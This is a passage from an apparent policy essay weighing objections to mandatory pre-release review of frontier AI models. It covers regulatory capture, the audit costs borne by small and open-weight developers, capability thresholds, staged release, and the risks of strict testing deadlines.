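AI Central argued that large labs already have the safety teams and auditors that future laws may require, while smaller companies and developers of open-weight models would have to pay to hire them. On this view, the labs' support for regulation is an attempt at regulatory capture. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have made the related argument that early restrictions on open models would leave a few companies with closed models holding a monopoly.

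A law can reduce this problem by covering only models above a high capability threshold. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even the most thorough audits would cost a frontier lab relatively little. The expense would be a greater burden for a smaller company that adapts someone else's model, so the government could pay for that company's first evaluation. The Food and Drug Administration already waives the fee for many small companies' first drug applications. But exempting companies based on their size would be a mistake, since a dangerous model from a small company can do as much damage as one from a large company.

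These measures do not fully answer the objection. Open-weight developers cannot monitor how people use a downloaded model, so a rule that requires monitoring could amount to a ban on open release. Congress would have to decide whether the risk from a given level of capability justifies such a ban, and it should not leave that decision to companies that sell only closed models.

The other objection is that mandatory review would keep useful models from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. The June shutdown supports this objection, since it took Mythos 5 away from organisations that were using it to repair their own software. A regulator could reduce this problem by allowing a staged release while it finishes testing, and by reviewing minor updates more lightly than models with new abilities.

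A strict deadline is a riskier solution. Drugs that American regulators approved just before their deadlines caused more safety problems later, and a hurried AI tester could also miss problems. Faster testing can also achieve only so much. As thezvi pointed out, the major labs already test their models before release, and a law requiring more tests will accomplish little unless someone can act on a bad result.
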